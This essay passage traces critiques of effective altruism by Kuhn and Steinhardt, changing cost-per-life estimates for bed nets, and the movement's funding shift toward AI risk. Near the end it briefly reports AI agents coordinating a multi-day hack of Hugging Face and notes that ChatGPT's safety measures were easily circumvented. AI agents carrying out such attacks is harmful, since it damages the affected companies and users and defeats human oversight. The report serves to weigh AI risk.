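Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in computer science, thought Kuhn had missed some of the movement's most serious problems. He published his own critique on 5 January 2014 and tried to choose arguments that would make readers uncomfortable and defensive. In that respect, his critique was closer than Kuhn's to the spirit of Bostrom's exercise.

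Steinhardt thought effective altruists relied too heavily on default options, especially earning to give through a job in finance or software. Students apply for these jobs much as they applied to college, and if they perform reasonably well, they can expect regular promotions and raises. He noted that one in six Yale graduates went into finance or consulting, and suspected the simple application process was part of the reason. He wanted more people to consider start-ups, academia (which he admitted might be self-serving) and roles that didn't exist yet, like those GiveWell's founders created for themselves. Kuhn had also complained that people chose careers by intuition, but Steinhardt's criticism is more useful because he identifies which careers people were drifting into and what made them attractive.

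Steinhardt also thought effective altruists used too few tools. They wanted a number for everything, so they relied on scientific studies, economic reports and rough calculations, and gave too little weight to things like the competence of an organization's staff. Their estimates often ignored "flow-through" effects, the indirect results of an action. For example, less disease in poor countries might eventually make the world more secure, but this is very hard to quantify. He worried that effective altruists might even be doing less good than ordinary donors. If so, they would still look better by their own standards, which leave out the ways ordinary donors might be outperforming them.

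Steinhardt praised GiveWell's blog for warning readers about default options and narrow tools. A reader added that the Centre for Effective Altruism had recently hired Owen Cotton-Barratt to work on flow-through effects and the choice of cause, and that GiveWell Labs was focusing on these questions too. The reader also defended putting numbers on beliefs, arguing that training in formal probabilities had made people more accurate in forecasting tournaments.

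Steinhardt also complained about overconfident claims. He said people would make a bold claim, give a rough justification when challenged, and add that "estimation is the best we have". This tended to end the conversation, even when background reading would have helped settle the question. He asked why more effective altruists hadn't taken a course on global security or learned about health in poor countries. The people who produced the estimates, such as the GiveWell staff member who ignored the deworming figures in his own giving, could be much more cautious than the people who repeated them.

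### The cost of saving a life

As evidence of overconfidence, Steinhardt pointed to the movement's changing estimates of the cost of saving a life. He wrote that Peter Singer had claimed in 2009 that $200 was enough, and that by 2011 people had discovered this was completely wrong. Effective altruists then began quoting other figures. The lowest were in the hundreds of dollars and included Giving What We Can's estimate for SCI, which turned out to be flawed. The highest was GiveWell's estimate of $1,600 for AMF, which later rose, as GiveWell had expected.

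A reader objected that Steinhardt had misrepresented Singer. In his 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, Singer reports a calculation by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Every 100 nets save one child a year, and a net lasts about five years. At $10 per net, $1,000 therefore saves five children, or one for every $200. Singer warns that the calculation counts nets received rather than nets used. If families used only half of them, each life would cost $400. He concludes that the true cost per life is between $200 and $2,000.

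Another reader replied that Singer did seem to endorse the $200 figure in his essay "The Singer Solution to World Poverty". But that essay is from 1999, so it can't support Steinhardt's claim about 2009. Steinhardt had repeated Singer's number without its caveats, which is what he was criticizing other people for doing.

| Period | Estimated cost per life saved | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $200 | Sachs's calculation for bed nets, if people use every net |
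| 2009 | $200 to $2,000 | Singer's range for effective charities |
| Around 2011 | Hundreds of dollars | Giving What We Can's estimate for SCI |
| Around 2011 | $1,600 | GiveWell's estimate for AMF |
| End of 2013 | About $3,400 | GiveWell's estimate for AMF |
| Early 2020s | About $5,500 | GiveWell's estimate for AMF |

GiveWell's cost estimate for AMF more than doubled in about two years. Prices in general rose only slightly in that time, so most of the increase must have come from better information or changes in method. This supports Steinhardt. It also points to a problem with choosing whichever charity has the best estimate, because a charity can rank first partly because of errors in its favor, and further research will then tend to make it look worse.

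Kuhn had predicted that the best known intervention would change and become more cost-effective. The increase from $3,400 to $5,500 seems to count against him, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Inflation alone would have raised $3,400 to roughly $4,300. GiveWell's methods also changed. By 2024, for example, it was cutting its estimate of cost-effectiveness in Uganda by 32% to account for other funders. If the $5,500 figure included a cut of that size and the 2013 figure included none, removing it would bring the later cost to $5,500 × 0.68, or about $3,700, which is less than the 2013 cost after inflation. Removing a 14% cut, the low end of the range GiveWell considered plausible, would bring it to about $4,700, which is more. The estimates therefore don't show whether nets became more or less cost-effective.

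Kuhn's prediction was about the best option available, whichever program that was, so comparing programs with cash transfers is a better test. With the multiplier for government money included, GiveWell's best guess for Deworm the World in late 2013 comes to 4.5 to 9 times as good as cash. In 2021, GiveWell was looking for programs at least 5 to 8 times as good as cash, so its minimum standard was about as high as the highest estimate on its 2013 list. Even without the money it planned to hold back, it would have had about $390 million to grant, more than twenty times the donations it tracked to its top charities in 2013.

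Kuhn was therefore partly right, at least within global health. GiveWell doesn't seem to have found anything dramatically better than its best options in 2013, but it found many more opportunities that were about as good. The comparison is rough, because GiveWell also changed how it valued different benefits and its deworming estimates were extremely uncertain. If it is roughly right, the gains from research and the loss of opportunities as they were funded nearly canceled out between 2013 and 2021. A donor who waited would have gained mainly from investment returns and lost any extra value from giving early.

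### Kuhn changes his mind

Kuhn softened some of the essay's criticisms within eight months. In an interview with Pablo Stafforini on 23 July 2014, he said that pretending to actually try was still a problem but "probably not huge in the scheme of things". He was no longer sure that too much money was going to global health. He thought he had been overconfident about where people gave, and more of them seemed to have started waiting to donate. He attributed the waiting largely to GiveWell's decision to stop recommending AMF and to the example of GiveWell's staff, many of whom had held back their own donations that year.

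Kuhn still suspected that people should save more of their donations, and he still wanted them to try more ways of giving, such as paying for independent research, scholarships or essay prizes. When Stafforini asked how the movement could become more self-aware, Kuhn said that he liked to think about its blind spots and kept a list of them. This is more practical than anything he proposed in the essay, though it is a personal habit rather than a procedure for the movement.

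Kuhn also said that most of the things he was happiest to have done, including running Harvard Effective Altruism, were unplanned. He had done them because they intuitively seemed like a cool thing to do. In the essay, he had given the same work as his example of getting closer to actually trying. Both accounts may be partly true, but if the later one is more accurate, his main example of careful choice was largely intuitive, and it still turned out well.

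In *Why is effective altruism new and obvious?*, Grace (2014) took up Kuhn's question of why nobody had thought of effective altruism sooner. LessWrong lists ten posts that link to the essay, including two copies of Steinhardt's critique, which appeared on two sites. Nine of the ten date from the first two years after the essay appeared, and the other is a 2024 post about collecting criticisms of effective altruism in one place.

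In a December 2021 comment on the EA Forum copy, Kuhn wrote that many people had liked the essay at the time, but that he didn't think its critiques had "stood up well". He thought Steinhardt had done a much better job of identifying real and persistent problems. He was glad to have written the essay, partly because it had helped to inspire Steinhardt's, but he didn't think its ideas had "ultimately mattered that much". He didn't say which of his critiques had held up poorly.

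## Whether the essay's concerns apply to the priority given to AI risk

Kuhn listed existential risk among the causes that might do more good than global health, but he didn't mention AI in the essay, so applying his arguments to AI risk goes beyond what he wrote. A reader on LessWrong was the first to start doing this, in 2013.

### The far future in the 2013 thread

In his comment about Stalins, Yudkowsky also made what he considered by far the most obvious criticism of effective altruism. He wrote that people looking back from 100,000,000 years in the future were unlikely to think that the most critical thing about this part of history was whether enough malaria nets reached the people who needed them. To him, the parts of the movement that didn't deal with existential risk were valuable only because they attracted attention and eventually brought people into "the actual plot". Gleiberman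 (2023) also attributes that phrase to him in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*.

Kuhn answered that his own criticism included this one. He thought that if effective altruists stopped settling for good enough, they would presumably stop arguing that fighting poverty might also be best for the far future, and would look for whatever really was best for it, without favoring an answer in advance. He endorsed this search but didn't say that it would lead them to AI.

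Other readers doubted that anyone could carry out such a search, because nobody can predict the distant effects of an action. One reply was that it's easier to tell whether work is aimed at a danger than to predict all its consequences. Asteroid detection has a plausible connection to extinction, while nobody knows what effects better health in poor countries will have over centuries. A later commenter pointed out that work aimed at a danger could also increase it, since a method for deflecting asteroids could send a harmless one toward Earth, by accident or on purpose. The commenter considered this likelier in the next century than a natural catastrophe.

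One reader also objected on moral grounds that people who never come to exist lose nothing, so extinction would be bad only for those alive at the time. Someone replied with the example of a bomb planted in a childcare center and set to go off in ten years, when it would kill six-year-olds who hadn't been born when it was planted. The first reader agreed that planting the bomb would be wrong, but said this was because it would kill children. The example shows that future people can matter, but not that failing to bring them into existence harms them, which is the point in dispute.

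The objection that has held up best came from a reader known as Eli, who said that very few organizations could show that they were reducing the chance that everyone dies. Eli wanted to be less likely to die within the next year but didn't know whom to pay for that. Eli had given $72 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's nonprofit, but as payment for his Harry Potter fan fiction. Eli granted that MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford were almost alone in thinking about AI risk, but considered this poor evidence that they were reducing it. Another reader didn't entirely trust MIRI's estimates of its own value but couldn't name any better ones.

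### How far the movement moved

The movement's members and its largest funder have since given AI much more weight. The EA Survey is the best record of members' opinions. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports about 1,850 answers and traces the rankings back to 2015. Rethink Priorities published the 2019 results, and Jamie E and Moss (2024) published the 2022 results in *EA Survey*.

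The funder grew out of GiveWell Labs and became Open Philanthropy. It made AI safety a priority in 2016 and is now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives its commitments for 2024 to 2026. The 2023 figure is an outside estimate quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*.

| Year | Highest-rated causes in the EA Survey | Funder's spending or commitments on AI safety |
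|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Global poverty, clearly ahead | – |
| 2019 | Global poverty, then research on choosing causes, then AI risk | – |
| 2022 | Global poverty and AI risk, closely followed by biosecurity | – |
| 2023 | – | About $46 million |
| 2024 | AI risk and global poverty, tied | $168 million |
| 2025 | – | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | On track for over $1 billion |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 may partly reflect different ways of counting. Coefficient's own figures show roughly a sixfold rise in two years, and in August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. AI's share of its giving also seems to have grown. Longterm Wiki quotes an outside estimate that AI safety made up about 12% of the funder's grants through 2024. Coefficient reportedly gave around $1 billion in total in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which would make AI's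 share about 35%.

Global health still receives substantial funding. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes a gift announced on 23 July 2026, which raised an earlier commitment of $175 million for the year. The gift is about two and a half times the $397 million that GiveWell directed from all its donors in a recent year. In the 2024 survey, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health, so members remain divided.

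80,000 Hours shifted more sharply in March 2025, when Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to *80,000 Hours pivots to AI*, a critical post by a newcomer to the movement, roughly 80% of new material would concern AGI. Older articles on other causes would stay online, though 80,000 Hours might not promote them. The change was less abrupt than it looked, since by Gleiberman's account AI and other existential risks had topped the organization's list of problems since 2016.

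### A change of mind or an old plan?

A defender of the movement could say that it did what Kuhn asked. Many members moved from the cause with the best data to AI risk, which had a more speculative case. They did so while the movement's funding grew many times over, which counts against his prediction of epistemic inertia. Nobody has shown that the essay contributed to this shift, and Kuhn thought in 2021 that its ideas hadn't mattered much.

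Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, rejects the idea that the leaders changed their minds. She followed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 texts, and based her account on 4,836 of them. She concludes that AI and existential risk were central to the founders' aims from the beginning, and that the founders presented global poverty to the public because it was easier to accept. Ord, for example, was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when he came up with Giving What We Can. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can discussed the project that became 80,000 Hours with a high-school student. The leader thought the project's members should talk about "lives saved" in public and let committed members hear about existential risk.

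If Gleiberman is right, the founders are poor evidence against inertia, because they kept the belief they started with. Her evidence is weaker for everyone else. The same pseudonymous leader guessed that only 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's members took an interest in existential risk, so many who now favor AI must have changed their minds or joined later. One member she quotes came for GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept the case for existential risk, and never felt tricked. Even if a collection of texts shows that leaders discussed AI early, it is hard to tell from those texts how they would have divided their money at the time.

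Even so, presenting one cause to newcomers and another to insiders makes the movement's agreement harder to interpret. Jan Kulveit, who became an effective altruist in 2016, learned at a conference in Oxford that the core members mostly favored the far future. He agreed with them, but the arrangement reminded him somewhat of "a conspiracy or a church". Newcomers who first hear the main conclusion after making friends and career plans in the movement have social and professional reasons to accept it, apart from the argument for it. Kuhn's worry about people who join for social reasons also applies to people who joined for good reasons and then took on their next belief from the people around them.

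### Rigor and haste

The contrast in rigor that bothered Kuhn is easy to find in AI funding. GiveWell put its charities through a long review in 2013, but in 2026 a typical grant at Coefficient Giving needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

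Coefficient defends the priority given to AI risk by arguing that AI may transform society within the next few years and that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. This reverses Kuhn's advice about waiting. AI safety is a young field, as charity research was in 2013, but a deadline greatly increases the extra value of acting early (the term *B* in the condition for waiting). A donor who expects a decisive change in 2029 gains little by finding the ideal grant in 2031. If the forecast is wrong, though, the donor will have rushed and chosen less carefully.

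On the EA Forum, a commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to a broader focus if, for instance, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. Such a commitment would be a practical remedy for epistemic inertia, and more definite than the self-awareness Kuhn proposed. The wording of the forecast affects when a failed forecast could be detected. Bowerman called AGI by 2030 plausible, while the version on the organization's site, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives "within the next decade", which would take five more years to check.

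Another critic thought 80,000 Hours was treating the comparison of causes as finished. Arden Koehler, who works there, replied that people and organizations have always had to choose some intermediate goal in order to do good. That is true, and Kuhn's own advice would be useless if nobody could act on a conclusion. But the advisers had also helped many people compare causes. *EA and Longtermism*, a July 2022 retreat memo, went further and urged recruiters who prioritized existential risk to talk more about it and less about effective altruism. People who arrive that way may do excellent work on AI without having asked whether something else would do more good. *The soul of EA is in trouble* warns that people who treat AI safety as the highest good may lose sight of the good it was meant to serve.

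### Whose judgment to trust

Pedersen and Moss asked whether the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. Respondents leaned slightly against deferring, and those who gave AI risk a high priority were more likely to disagree with it. So people who prioritize AI risk don't see themselves as following conventional authority. But the question didn't cover deference to other effective altruists, which is what critics usually mean. Gleiberman quotes a member who wrote in 2020 that "basically all the smart EA people I trust" favored the long-term future, and who felt a vague obligation to join them.

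Involvement in the movement was the strongest predictor of how people ranked causes. Highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of resources to go to longtermist causes, which aim to improve the long-run future, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. For causes that help people in the near term, highly engaged respondents favored 29.6% and the less engaged 45.8%. Perhaps members find the case for prioritizing AI risk convincing once they have studied it. They may also adopt their friends' opinions, or those who disagree may leave, as Gleiberman thinks many did after 2018. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but following the same people for several years, including those who leave, would help.

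Deference can be reasonable. Nobody has time to check the evidence on malaria nets, AI and animal welfare, and a donor who trusted GiveWell in 2013 was deferring too. Deference works best when the trusted people have reached their views independently. Suppose eleven advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, although their agreement will look more impressive.

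Advisers on AI safety are not fully independent of one another. Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Members look to both for evidence. The two may still have reached correct findings separately, but a donor shouldn't treat concern from all three organizations as three independent pieces of evidence.

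Kuhn's complaint about a narrow membership is harder to test. Critics can point out that a movement full of programmers and mathematicians has decided that a problem in computer science matters most. The pattern resembles Kuhn's own early plan to write proof-checking software. One commenter on *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* suggested, without offering data, that people who are good at orderly systems, such as programmers, expect society to be just as predictable, and that this also draws them to longtermism. In the 2024 survey, men gave only marginally more to longtermist causes than other respondents, and being white made no substantial difference. These comparisons include only people who had already joined, so they don't show how a more varied movement would have chosen.

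### Kuhn joins Anthropic

Kuhn later went to work in AI. After about eight years at Wave, which provides mobile money services in Africa, he left his position as chief technology officer to join Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His post about the move is undated, but he mentions that ChatGPT was available and Claude was still in private testing, so he most likely wrote it in early 2023.

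Kuhn writes in *Leaving Wave, joining Anthropic* that he left because Wave's engineers could manage without him and because AI progress worried him. Language models were reaching human level at new tasks faster than anyone had expected, while their developers could guarantee almost nothing about how they would behave. He then looked for the organization working on alignment where his experience managing engineers would be most useful.

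Karnofsky was one of the main people who convinced Kuhn. Kuhn considered him one of the most careful thinkers he knew, and noticed when Karnofsky went from finding the danger "wild and unlikely" to spending most of his time worrying about it. This deference is fairly defensible because Karnofsky had built his reputation on demanding evidence from charities, so his change of mind was some evidence that the danger was real.

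Kuhn warned in a note that much of his enthusiasm for Anthropic came from vetting by people he trusted. He wanted to avoid an "information cascade", in which people copy one another's conclusions and each copy looks like new support. He thought the company probably sped up the race to build powerful AI at least somewhat. Most of his advisers considered that worth it, and some were quite uncertain. He planned to work out his own view but expected it to take a while.

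His choice fits both accounts of the movement, because he changed direction in response to new evidence but acted before checking an important part of the argument. He left a company that clearly benefited its customers and took up work whose overall effect was uncertain. This was one person's decision, and his skills and circumstances also influenced it.

### The danger and the effect of the money

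Whether members were right to worry about AI is a separate question from whether they had good reasons at the time. A person can reach a true belief by copying friends, and later events can confirm the belief without showing how the person came to it.

Later events have weakened some of the doubts from 2013. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. AI systems capable of this were hypothetical in 2013. The hack was far from an extinction event, but it makes harmful autonomous AI hard to dismiss as too distant to think about usefully.

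The moral objection about people who never exist has also become less important. In a comment on the 2024 survey, a reader noted that anyone who expects a catastrophe within ten years can worry about it entirely for the sake of people alive today. The survey team replied that respondents who rated AI highly still gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category as others did. So the long-term future matters to many supporters of AI work, though the case for that work no longer depends on it.

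Eli's objection is stronger. Suppose a funder spends $1 billion on AI safety in a year. The same money would save about 182,000 people if spent on malaria nets, at about $5,500 per life saved. With 8 billion people alive, the AI spending would match this if it lowered the probability of everyone dying by about 1 in 44,000, for example from 10% to 9.998%. The comparison ignores future generations, smaller disasters and the ages of those saved. By that standard, AI work could easily be the better use of the money, but nobody can observe such a small change in the risk.

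It is also uncertain whether the spending lowers the risk at all. Gleiberman's 2023 list of groups that committed effective altruists thought especially effective includes OpenAI, whose agents later attacked Hugging Face. Kuhn had a similar worry about Anthropic. Suppose a program of grants has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. On average, it lowers the risk by only a fifth of that amount, so to match the nets it would have to be able to change the risk by about 1 in 8,800.

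Donors have to rely on intermediate results, such as whether a safety method still works when someone tries to defeat it. In his post about Anthropic, Kuhn cited one such result, that people could easily get around the best-known safety measures, including ChatGPT's.
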